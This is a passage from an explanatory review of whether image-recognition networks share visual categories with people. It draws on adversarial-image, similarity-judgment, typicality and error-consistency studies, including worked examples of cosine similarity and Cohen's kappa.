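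The overall scores are correlations over all images and categories together, so they could hide a category on which a network matches people well. But Golan and colleagues observe that when both networks were standard classifiers, the CIFAR-10 images didn't appear to contain objects from any of the ten categories. This is evidence against these networks sharing human-like representations for any of those categories, although it's a judgment by eye and none of the ten is a repeating pattern like a fence.

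A failed search for an image that two networks classify differently is also informative. If both networks drew the boundary between two categories exactly where people do, no image could make them disagree about it. Such images should therefore be hard to find when both networks share a category with people. Finding one doesn't show which network differs from people, so the human ratings are still necessary.

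Those ratings would support a breakdown by category. The researchers balanced the images so that, for every pair of networks, each network had each category as its target twice. That gives 16 images per digit for every digit classifier and 24 per category for every CIFAR-10 network. The data are public, so someone could calculate whether people consistently side with a network on some categories.

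### Small changes that nudge people

Gaziv and colleagues changed images enough to alter what people saw. Much smaller changes also have an effect, and for these there is a published comparison between categories.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of the same photograph. In one experiment, they took a photograph of, for example, an omelette and altered one copy to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make networks classify it as a truck. They asked participants which copy looked more like a cat, with no time limit. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

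When no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the networks' preferred copy 52% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A network that wasn't used to design the changes chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people varied between categories. Three experiments each compared four conditions, with targets such as cat, dog, bird and bottle, and the condition explained about 9% to 13% of the variation in people's scores. But the effect was reliably above chance in all four conditions of every experiment, so the categories differ in degree, with no sign that people and networks share some categories and not others. This would be expected if every category mixed shared and unshared features in different proportions. However, the experiments compared very few categories, and some of the differences could come from the particular photographs.

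### Newer networks

More training data doesn't seem to remove the mismatch. Feather and colleagues repeated the metamer test on CLIP and four other networks trained on larger datasets, and people again had more trouble recognising metamers made from the late layers. Across all their networks, those that did better on unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, didn't produce metamers that were easier for people to recognise.

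The network's design may matter. Veerabadran and colleagues compared small changes to photographs generated with a transformer and with a convolutional network of similar accuracy, both aimed at the same category. People reliably chose the transformer's version as the better cat, dog, bird or bottle. The transformer's changes followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. The published test combines the four categories, so the advantage could be larger for some than for others.

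Transformers still accept meaningless images, however, as Gupta and colleagues found when they evolved static for ViT-B/16.

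## Similarity judgments sorted by kind of object

People's responses to unusual images such as fooling images and metamers depend partly on the search method that produced them. Similarity judgments avoid this problem because they need only ordinary photographs. People judge how alike two photographs are, or which of three is least like the others, and the experimenter checks whether the network's features place the same photographs close together. This comparison doesn't require anyone to name an object, and it doesn't use softmax confidence.

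People can find two things similar for reasons that have little to do with how they look. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) gives the example of a beer bottle, which resembles a soda because both are drinks and resembles cigarettes because both are age-restricted. A network trained only on images has little opportunity to learn about age limits. A mismatch between people and a network may therefore come from what people know about objects as well as how they see them.

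### Six sets of photographs

For *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) collected 120 photographs for each of six sets: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixture. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs from the same set on a scale from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 possible pairs in a set got ten ratings.

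For the networks, they recorded the activity of the last hidden layer, which in VGG is a list of 4,096 numbers per photograph. To compare two photographs, they multiplied their values on each feature, gave each product a weight, and added up the results:

$$S(x,y) = w_1 x_1 y_1 + w_2 x_2 y_2 + \dots + w_n x_n y_n$$

Here $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the values of the two photographs on the first feature, and $w_1$ is its weight. The raw comparison sets all the weights to 1, while the reweighted comparison uses the weights that best reproduce people's ratings. Reweighting can make a feature count for more or less, but it can't add a feature that the network lacks.

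The table gives the share of the variation in people's ratings that VGG explained. VGG was the best of the networks for every set.

| Set | Raw | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new photographs | Reliability of people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 0.90 |
| Automobiles | 51% | 79% | 58% | 0.83 |
| Mixture | 37% | 72% | 54% | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 27% | 53% | 36% | 0.57 |
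| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 0.65 |

Both reweighted columns show how well the program predicts ratings for new pairs. In the first, the photographs in those pairs may also have appeared in other pairs used for the fit. In the second, neither photograph was used. For furniture, this stricter test cuts the fit from 67% to 35%, so much of the apparent improvement was specific to the photographs used for the fit.

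The raw fit for animals is three times the fit for furniture, partly because people rated furniture less consistently. Dividing each fit by the reliability of the ratings roughly corrects for this and gives 64% for animals and 29% for furniture. With reweighting and new photographs, the corrected figures are 82% and 54%. Reweighting narrows the gap, but animals still have the highest fit and furniture the lowest.

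This looks like moderate support for the hypothesis, at least if sharing is a matter of degree, but the sets may also differ in difficulty. Animals fall into obvious groups, and when Peterson and colleagues drew people's ratings as a map and as a family tree, the animals formed distinct clusters. VGG's raw features showed neither the clusters nor the tree, and reweighting them restored most of both. In a set with fewer obvious groups, such as fruits, more of the variation comes from subtle differences that are harder to predict.

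The training labels could also matter, since 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Peterson and colleagues' animal photographs included no dogs, but a network trained to separate so many breeds may learn fine distinctions that are useful for other animals. That would be a real difference between animals in general and other kinds of object.

Weights learned on one set of objects didn't help with the others, although they should have if people and VGG had the same features and differed only in one general set of weights. Weights learned on animals explained 2% of the variation for furniture, and weights learned on fruits explained 14% for vegetables, about half of what the raw features explained. Peterson and colleagues' explanation is that each set involves only a small part of the network's features and provides no information about the rest. When they fitted a single set of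 weights to all six sets together, the variation explained rose from 30% to 60%.

They also left out one set at a time and reported fits between 53% and 63%. If these are fits to the omitted set, they are good evidence that the same weights suit every kind of object. But the lowest figure is for leaving out animals, the easiest set, and the 63% for fruits is higher than the reliability of people's ratings of fruits. The figures would make more sense as fits to the five remaining sets, in which case they wouldn't test whether the weights transfer to a new kind of object.

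A follow-up experiment tested whether the weights matter for how people learn categories. A program sorted new photographs into two, three or four groups, using either the raw or the reweighted similarities, and 2,880 people learned the groups by trial and error. Some of them learned groups based on older image features that did not come from a network. With VGG's features, people learned the reweighted groups more easily than the raw ones. The size of this benefit differed reliably between the six sets, so it too varies by kind of object.

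### Good and bad examples of a category

The hypothesis is about single categories such as chain-link fences, whereas a set like "furniture" contains many categories. Typicality ratings come closer to testing single categories because they measure how good an example of its category something is. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) summarises the evidence that people treat membership as a matter of degree. People largely agree on which members are typical, confirm more quickly that those members belong, and recall them more often.

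A network's score for a label is the natural counterpart to people's typicality rankings. Suppose people rank five photographs of fences from most to least typical, and the network's scores give the same order but with two neighbours swapped. The rank correlation is 0.9. If the network puts people's first to fifth penguins in fourth, first, fifth, second and third place, the correlation is −0.1. Similar results with many more photographs would be evidence that the network shares human-like representations for some categories but not others. They would not show whether the network ranks fences by the mesh or by something correlated with typicality, such as a plain background.

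Peterson and colleagues mention that Lake, Zaremba and colleagues had some success in 2015 using deep networks to predict typicality ratings for photographs. The correlations for separate categories matter more here than the overall success.

*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) compares the probabilities that language models give to category names with typicality rankings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975. Every model's probabilities had a significant positive correlation with the rankings in nearly all the categories, but the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the category. The categories with the strongest effect also differed between models that predict the next word and models that fill in missing words. These models process text, so the result isn't evidence about vision, but it suggests that a list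 of "shared" categories found with one type of network may not hold for another.

Combining images with text may bring models closer to people. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, cite earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Vemuri and colleagues, in which typicality effects were much stronger in models that use both than in models that use only one. In their own experiment, on naming, two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, described 28,250 photographs from 565 categories. Both used the everyday name, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or the breed, a few percentage points more often for living things than for other objects. People have a similar tendency. However, a small difference between two groups of hundreds of categories is weak evidence about any single category.

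### Choosing the odd one out

The largest comparison of this kind uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) analysed 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people, who saw three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out.

Some of these choices are easy, as with a cat, a dog and a candelabra. Others are ambiguous, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure this ambiguity, the researchers who collected the answers gave 1,000 of the triplets to 25 people each. They concluded that no method could match more than about 67.2% of individual answers, because people disagree. Random choice would match 33.3%.

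A network answers by finding the most similar pair, which leaves the third photograph as the odd one out. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of features *x* and *y*:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k y_k^2}}$$

It is 1 if the features have the same proportions and 0 if the two photographs have no features in common.

Suppose the photographs show a baseball bat, a tennis racket and a broom. Most people choose the broom, because the other two are for sport. An invented network has only two features:

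| Photograph | Long and thin | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball bat | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tennis racket | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Broom | 1.0 | 0 |

The cosines are as follows:

| Pair | Original features | "Sport" multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bat and broom | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Bat and racket | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Racket and broom | 0.64 | 0.27 |

With the original features, the bat and the broom are the closest pair, so the network picks the racket as the odd one out and disagrees with people. The network already has the relevant feature, "sport", but gives it too little weight. Tripling that weight makes the bat and the racket the closest pair, so the network picks the broom.

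To find out how often this happens in real networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a linear transformation for each network. The transformation works like the reweighting above but can also mix features. They fitted it to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for large values. They measured similarity by the inner product instead of the cosine, which would lead to the same choices in the example. The objects in the test triplets never appeared in training.

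| Network | Training images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, best version | ImageNet | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ViT-L/16, a transformer | ImageNet | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with text | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14, a very large transformer | About 3 billion labelled images | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Before the transformation, AlexNet, a 2012 design, matched people's similarity judgments better than this version of CLIP did. Afterwards, CLIP matched them far better than AlexNet did, which means its features contained much more of the information people use than its raw similarities suggested.

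A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted how well it matched people's similarity judgments, with a correlation of 0.099 across all the networks. Roads and Love also found that better classifiers didn't match human judgments better. They used a different task, in which people saw one photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it.

The transformation seems to capture something general about how people judge similarity. Without further fitting, it also improved the match with two other sets of judgments, in which people arranged photographs on a screen with similar ones close together.

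### Strong and weak concepts

The averages don't show whether networks do better on some kinds of object than on others, so Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the concept that decides them. They used a statistical model called VICE, which learns only from people's answers and never processes the images. It describes each object by its values on 45 interpretable dimensions, such as "animal" or "food", and predicts about 64% of the answers, close to the 67.2% limit.

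They first kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. For each triplet, they added together the two most similar objects' values on each dimension, then assigned the triplet to the dimension with the largest sum. If the bat and the racket had values of 1.2 and 1.5 on "sport" and of 0.9 and 0.4 on "long and thin", the sums would be 2.7 and 1.3, and the triplet would count towards "sport".

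Muttenthaler and colleagues chart the scores for each concept and describe only the pattern in words. Before the transformation, the pattern was irregular. On an animal concept, the networks trained on ImageNet did clearly worst and those trained on images with text did well. But on vehicles, versions of ResNet trained on ImageNet did best, and the image-text networks were among the worst. The best ImageNet network also beat the very large transformer on tools, technology, paper and liquids.

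The transformation made the results more regular. Networks trained on images with text and the very large transformer did best on almost every concept. Food and animals were easy to recover from most networks' features, but royal and sports-related objects were hard to recover from those of ImageNet networks. The image-text networks and the very large transformer had their biggest lead on the last two concepts.

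If a concept is weak before the linear transformation and strong after it, the network had the information but used it differently from people. If it stays weak, the last layer probably lacks the information, or contains it in a form that a linear transformation can't extract. The animal concept seems to fit the first case for ImageNet networks, and royal and sports-related objects are closer to the second.

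Muttenthaler and colleagues link the weakness to importance, since concepts that matter less for people's choices were generally harder to recover. That may partly explain sport, which ranks 17th of the 45 dimensions. It doesn't explain royal objects well, because they rank seventh, ahead of vehicles. Royal objects may be hard to recover because they have little in common visually. A crown doesn't look much like a throne, and people group them because they know who uses them.

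Image captions could supply that knowledge, since they often mention what things are for. But they can't be essential, because the very large transformer learned from labels alone and did about as well. Its training set had around 30,000 categories, and the greater variety of images and labels may have helped.

Before the transformation, ImageNet networks chose wrongly about 10% to 30% of the time even on triplets where people nearly all agree. The very large transformer and most of the image-text networks had error rates close to zero on these triplets.

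### What an "animal" dimension contains

A network can score high for animals without having the same concept of an animal as people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the concepts directly in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024) by treating VGG-16 as a participant. They generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network's features and used the same method to derive dimensions from these choices and from 4.7 million human answers. This produced 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

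The researchers then matched each human dimension with the closest network dimension. The best matches had correlations of up to 0.80, and the rest declined gradually. This gradual decline fits a mixture of shared and unshared features better than it fits a network that shares some concepts completely and lacks the others. Such a network should have produced one group of high correlations and one group of low ones. It also took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the overall similarity between people and the network, a correlation of 0.55, so that similarity didn't depend on a few good matches.

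Even dimensions that matched well differed in content. The human animal dimension consistently included animals, but some of those animals had very low values on the network's version. The network's dimension also had high values for natural objects, cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues don't say why, but photographs of animals often include the enclosure, and a network that learns from photographs may not separate the animal from it.

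This example is similar to the fence example that led to the hypothesis. People and the network may both respond to mesh, but the network may also treat it as evidence of an animal. Both would label a picture of a fence correctly, but their judgments of what else resembles it would differ.

Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning. They judged many of the network's dimensions to be about appearance, such as "round" or "green", or about both appearance and meaning. People and the network also made many of the same choices based on different dimensions. A person might group a lime with a lemon because both are citrus fruits, while the network might do so because both are round.

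### Whether the weak concepts caught up

By 2022, the networks with larger and more varied training sets had already caught up considerably with people on royal and sports-related objects. But after the transformation, those networks matched people less well than ImageNet networks did on outdoor-related and powdery objects.

The overall match also levelled off. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the image-text networks and the very large transformer all scored about 60% to 61.5%, although the image-text networks' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. They suspected that more data alone wouldn't close the remaining gap.

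A 2026 result suggests that the labels may matter more than the amount of data. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to distinguish only a few very broad classes. They made the labels as follows:

1. They ran all the ImageNet photographs through an existing network, such as CLIP, and recorded its features.
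2. They found the direction along which these features vary most, then the next such direction, and so on.
3. They split the photographs at the midpoint of each direction. One split gives two classes, two splits give four, and three give eight.
4. They trained a new network from scratch to predict the class of each photograph.

The new networks had a design like AlexNet's. For comparison, Mehta and Bonner trained the same design on the usual 1,000 categories.

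They then compared the networks' similarities for the THINGS objects with a model of people's odd-one-out choices, without refitting. The network trained on eight classes from CLIP matched people better than the 1,000-category network and every existing network they tested, including CLIP. Coarse labels also beat the 1,000 categories when they cut the training set to 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the original.

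To check whether the coarse labels had passed on some of CLIP's knowledge, Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained on these classes did slightly worse than the one trained on labels from CLIP but better than the 1,000-category network.

The researchers broke the results down more finely than any earlier study had. For each object, such as a gorilla, they correlated the network's measures of its similarity to the other 1,853 objects with people's judgments. The eight-class network had the higher correlation for 82% of the objects and the higher average in all ten broad groups. The improvement was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing.

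So the coarse labels helped with concepts generally, not just a few weak ones. Mehta and Bonner don't report separately on royal or sports-related objects, and it would be surprising if three distinctions such as "indoor or outdoor" led a network to group crowns with thrones.

Training never required the eight-class network to recognise gorillas or chimpanzees, or to tell them apart. It still matched people's similarity judgments better for most objects, probably because much of the variation in those judgments comes from broad divisions such as animals, food and vehicles. A network can therefore score well on this measure for gorillas by placing them near other animals and far from engines, even if it has no human-like representation of gorillas in particular.

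Researchers can also train networks directly on human judgments, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). If a weak concept improves after such training, the network can learn it. But the improvement is only weak evidence on whether ordinary training on labels produces the same concept, which is the hypothesis for categories like the fence. A fair test would also need new objects and preferably a new task, because a network trained on odd-one-out answers should do well on more of them.

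### How refitting can favour the wrong network

Many of these conclusions depend on results obtained after transforming the networks' features. For a network with 4,096 features, the transformation in the odd-one-out study has nearly 17 million adjustable values, while the training sets had about 433,000 triplets. Penalising large values and testing on new objects protect against memorising the answers, but they don't guarantee that the network with the best score is the one most like people.

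Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with simulated participants, so they knew which network had produced the answers. They fitted 20 networks to the human odd-one-out data and adjusted each one's randomness so that its answers were as variable as people's. Then they used one network to generate a set of answers, fitted all 20 to those answers from scratch, and checked which best predicted new ones. If the method works, the network that generated the answers should predict best.

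With 4.2 million triplets for training, the network that had generated the answers won less than 80% of the time. With 100,000, it won less than half the time. The method did better than the 5% expected from random choice among 20 networks, but most experiments collect far fewer than 4.2 million triplets. The errors were also systematic, because a version of CLIP often won when another network had generated the answers.

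For example, suppose a second network comparing the bat, racket and broom gives "sport" three times as much weight from the start. It chooses the broom without refitting, as people do. After refitting, the first network makes the same choice, and the test can no longer distinguish them. Avitan and Golan found that the networks whose similarities changed most during refitting tended to be the hardest to identify from their own simulated answers.

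Giving every network the same number of adjustable values didn't solve the problem. Simpler transformations made the right network easier to identify, but they also made the predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan recommend restricting what the transformation can do and choosing images on which the networks disagree, as in the earlier experiments with controversial stimuli.

Their simulations compared whole networks rather than individual concepts, but the same problem could affect the concept scores. A transformation that improves the score for "sport" might use a feature for sports equipment, or it might use one for the green turf that happens to appear with it. Either could work on new objects. It is therefore safer to say that a concept can be recovered from the network's features than that the network represents it as people do. This objection applies less to the scores before refitting,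 which are the ones that show the irregular pattern.

### Kinds of object and single categories

"Food" is a much broader concept than "chain-link fence", and the odd-one-out task mostly tests whether a network can tell foods from other objects. If a tenth of the objects were foods, 2.7% of random triplets would contain exactly two foods, and only 0.1% would contain three. A triplet with three foods requires a choice among foods, but in a triplet with two, the network only has to pick the object that isn't food. A network could therefore do very well on food without grouping strawberries with raspberries as people do.

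Peterson and colleagues' sets test finer distinctions, and food does less well on these. VGG's raw features explained only 27% of the variation in similarity among fruits and the same among vegetables, less than half of what the reliability of the ratings would allow. The studies used different methods and networks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But food is one of the strongest concepts in the other study, while fruits and vegetables are two of the weaker sets in this one. Whether a network shares "food" with people seems to depend on whether the test involves telling food from other things or judging which foods are alike. Animals do better on both tests, although ImageNet networks needed the transformation to do well on the broad one.

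Another limitation of the odd-one-out data is that people saw only one photograph of each kind of object, so a good match for a gorilla could be due to gorillas or to that photograph. For a broad concept, the peculiarities of single photographs should largely cancel out because many objects contribute. For a single category, the data have the same weakness as the first experiments on fooling images.

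Roads and Love provide the best data for separating the two. They collected similarity judgments for all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, about 50 for each of 1,000 categories, including the chain-link fence and the computer keyboard. Their 2020 release contains 384,277 trials from 5,572 people. They used these trials to build a map that places photographs closer together the more similar people find them.

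With such a map, someone could take each photograph, such as one of a fence, and calculate how well a network's similarities between it and all the other photographs match people's. The intraclass correlation would then show how much of the variation in that match comes from the category rather than the individual photograph. The calculation should also use only close alternatives, such as nets, grilles and window screens for the fence, so that broad distinctions don't dominate the result.

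A program selected the trials it predicted would be most informative, so they aren't a random sample, and simple counts of people's choices could mislead. The map for the full set also hadn't stabilized when Roads and Love described it. Each photograph was the one to be matched in fewer than eight trials on average, so positions within a category may be too uncertain for a fine comparison. Collecting more judgments on perhaps 20 categories would be an easy way to find out.

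## Errors on whole categories and errors on single images

Recognition errors allow a more direct comparison of categories with images, because people and networks answer the same question about the same picture and each answer is right or wrong. If a network shares the category "zebra" with people, it should recognize zebras about as accurately as they do and fail on the same pictures of zebras. By 2018, networks trained on ImageNet largely matched people on which objects were hard to recognize, but not on which images of those objects were hard.

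### Hard objects and hard images

The main evidence comes from Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*. They rendered 24 objects, including a zebra, a dog, a camel, an elephant and a bear, 100 times each. Every image had a random position, size and pose for the object, and a random background so that viewers couldn't use the scene to identify it. An image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by pictures of two objects, and the viewer chose the one that had been in the image. The 24 objects form 276 pairs.

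The researchers pooled the answers of 1,472 people. They also tested five macaque monkeys, which answered on a touchscreen for drops of juice, and several networks, from AlexNet to Inception-v3. They retrained only the last layer of each network to recognise the 24 objects.

They scored performance by sensitivity, which corrects for a habit of giving one answer too often:

$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

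*Z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who answers "dog" for 84% of dogs and 16% of other objects has a sensitivity of about 2.

The comparisons between images focused on ten images per object. The object's average score was subtracted from each image's score, leaving a measure of how much harder or easier that image was than others of the same object. Differences between images of the same object accounted for 52% of the variation in how hard people found the images.

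Finally, they corrected the correlations for noise. If *r* is the correlation between a network's scores and people's, and $r_n$ and $r_p$ are the correlations between two halves of the network's data and two halves of people's data, the corrected figure is

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_n\,r_p}}$$

For example, if two halves of the human data correlate at 0.64 and the network always gives the same answer to the same image, correcting for noise raises a raw correlation of 0.50 to 0.625. A perfect model of the pooled human data should score 1.

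| What the scores describe | Number of scores | Five other people | Monkeys | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hard each object is | 24 | 0.97 | 0.90 | Close to the monkeys or higher |
| How hard each pair is to tell apart | 276 | 0.94 | 0.77 | Above 0.8 |
| How hard each image is for its object | 240 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| How hard each image is against each wrong answer | 5,520 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

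Of the networks, Inception-v3 had the errors most like people's, and on whole objects it matched people about as well as the monkeys did. On single images, every network matched people significantly less well than the monkeys did. Training Inception-v3 on 6.9 million similar renderings of other objects didn't help, and neither did imitating the way the retina samples an image.

Macaques are a useful comparison because they matched people's image-level errors without knowing any names for the objects. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports an image-by-image correlation with people of 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets.

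Monkeys don't share every category with people, however. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reports that monkeys could learn to separate indoor from outdoor scenes, or large from small objects, and apply the rule to new images. They failed to do the same with Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people separate well. The hypothesis describes this kind of split, though the monkeys were learning broad rules, and their failure seems to reflect a lack of cultural knowledge.

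### Matching averages with opposite errors

A network can match people exactly on how hard each of two objects is to recognize, yet do worse on the images that people find easier. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Image | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra 1 | 95% | 85% |
| Zebra 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Zebra 3 | 85% | 95% |
| Camel 1 | 75% | 55% |
| Camel 2 | 65% | 65% |
| Camel 3 | 55% | 75% |

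Both average 90% on zebras and 65% on camels. Their accuracies across all six images have a moderate correlation of 0.58, which comes entirely from this difference between the two animals. Subtracting each animal's average changes the correlation to −1.

Averages can match for reasons that have little to do with shared features. How hard an object is to recognize depends partly on which other objects it must be distinguished from. People, monkeys and networks all often confused camels with dogs, which are similar by almost any reasonable visual measure. Rajalingham and colleagues also found that people, monkeys and Inception-v3 all did better when the object was large, central and in a typical pose. But size, position, pose and contrast together explained only about 10% of the networks' remaining mismatch with people on single images.

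The mismatch was systematic. Copies of Inception-v3 with different random starting weights shared 79% of the variation in their departures from human scores. Inception-v3 shared 70% with networks of other designs but only 39% with the monkeys. If ImageNet networks do represent some categories as people do, those categories are probably much the same across networks.

### Error consistency

Sensitivity scores for single images require a great many answers. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a simpler measure called error consistency, which needs only one answer per image from each observer. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected share of such images is

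$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency, known as Cohen's kappa, is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share. Kappa is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors coincide only as often as chance predicts.

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. By chance, they should both be right on 64 images and both wrong on 4, so they should agree on 68%. If they agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. They are then both wrong on 7 images instead of the expected 4.

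According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025), two equally accurate observers would have a kappa of 0.19 if one copied the other's answer 19% of the time and otherwise answered independently.

Kappa has a lower maximum when two observers differ in accuracy. In the experiment on black silhouettes that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people averaged 75% correct and networks 54%. Even if a network with that accuracy failed on every image that a typical person failed on, its extra errors would limit kappa to about 0.56, whereas two equally accurate people could reach 1.

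### Kappa for one category

To calculate kappa for zebras, an experimenter uses only the zebra images and both observers' accuracies on zebras. Accuracies for the whole test would give the wrong value for the agreement expected by chance.

A kappa calculated across all categories can also be misleading, for the same reason as the correlation across the six animal images. Suppose two observers each get 95% of zebras and 55% of camels right, and their errors within each category are independent. Kappa is then 0 within each category. But if there are equal numbers of zebras and camels, the observers are both right or both wrong on 70.5% of all images, compared with the 62.5% expected by chance from their overall accuracy of 75%. That gives a kappa of 0.21, about the same as in the earlier example, although the observers agree only on which category is harder.

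Separate kappas avoid this problem but leave few errors to count. The silhouette experiment had 160 images in 16 categories, or about ten per category. If two observers each get eight of ten images right, there are only three possible results:

| Errors in common | Kappa | Probability if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 36% |
| 2 | 1 | 2% |

One image makes the difference between apparent disagreement and a higher kappa than most networks ever reach with people.

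Klein and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Testing 16 categories separately would therefore require 16,000 trials per observer. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) removes some of the noise by comparing the network with the share of ten people who recognised each image, rather than with each person individually. This makes the human data more reliable, but it doesn't make up for having as few as ten images.

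The measure works worst for the categories that suggested the hypothesis. If people and a network both recognise every photograph of a fence, kappa is undefined because there are no errors to compare. If only one of them makes any mistakes, kappa is 0. The experimenter would have to make the fences harder to recognise, but the method chosen could affect some categories more than others. Blurring may remove a fine mesh but leave the outline of a penguin intact, so the same amount of blur could make fences impossible to recognise and penguins only slightly harder.

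### Which wrong answer?

Kappa also ignores what observers mistake an image for, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, give the example of two systems with almost the same accuracy, one of which takes bears for cats and the other for books. They propose two additional measures:

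- **Misclassification agreement** uses only the images that both observers get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong label, corrected for chance.
- **Class-level error similarity** compares how each observer's errors on a category are distributed over the wrong labels. The observers don't need to have seen the same images.

A person and a network can make identical class-level errors without misclassifying any of the same images. Suppose both classify the same 50 images of bears, and each gets ten wrong, calling eight dogs and two cats. If the network's ten images are all different from the person's, their class-level errors still match exactly, but kappa is −0.25.

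The class-level measure could help test the hypothesis, since Xu and colleagues calculate a distance for each category before adding the distances up. Reporting the distances separately would show whether a network's mistakes about bears resemble people's more than its mistakes about boats do. The distances still couldn't show whether the network and people misclassify the same images of bears.

van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, provide one of the few published comparisons by category. They taught 65 people and three networks to distinguish seven primates: gorillas, chimpanzees, orangutans, gibbons, spider monkeys, baboons and ring-tailed lemurs. Each had 15 training photographs per category. The test photographs were either twisted into a whirl, at one of three strengths, or covered with a strong colour.

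People did better overall, with a median of 74% correct on the altered photographs, compared with 46% to 52% for the networks. But under heavy distortion, the networks did better than people on a few categories, such as gorillas and baboons. Most correlations between people's errors and the networks' were not significant, but van Dyck and Gruber warn that mild distortions produced too few errors to estimate these correlations reliably.

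These results are weak evidence of differences between categories. The test had 12 photographs per category, divided among four kinds of alteration, so the networks' advantage on heavily distorted gorillas depends on about three photographs. A higher score also isn't a sign of a shared representation, because a network that recognises a distorted gorilla when people can't is probably using features that people don't use.

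### Error consistency in larger models

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found very low error consistency between people and networks on the cue-conflict images from the earlier work on texture and shape. Kappa with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50 and 0.080 for AlexNet, compared with 0.331 between people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so the two networks' errors were much more similar to each other than to people's.

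Unequal accuracy may explain some of the gap. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) applied kappa to recordings from monkeys' brains and found an average of 0.13 between networks and monkeys. That is still low, but kappa between the monkeys was only 0.22, about the same as between networks.

Larger and more varied training sets seem to have helped models match people. In Klein and colleagues' reanalysis of data on 52 models and 17 kinds of image distortion, a CLIP transformer matched people best. People were still more consistent with each other than with any model. Most of the ranking below the top was uncertain because the models' confidence intervals overlapped with those of their neighbours.

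*LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with new distortions for models trained on web-scale data, reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45. These are much higher than the 2020 figures, but the images and accuracies also differ, so the increase doesn't reflect only progress.

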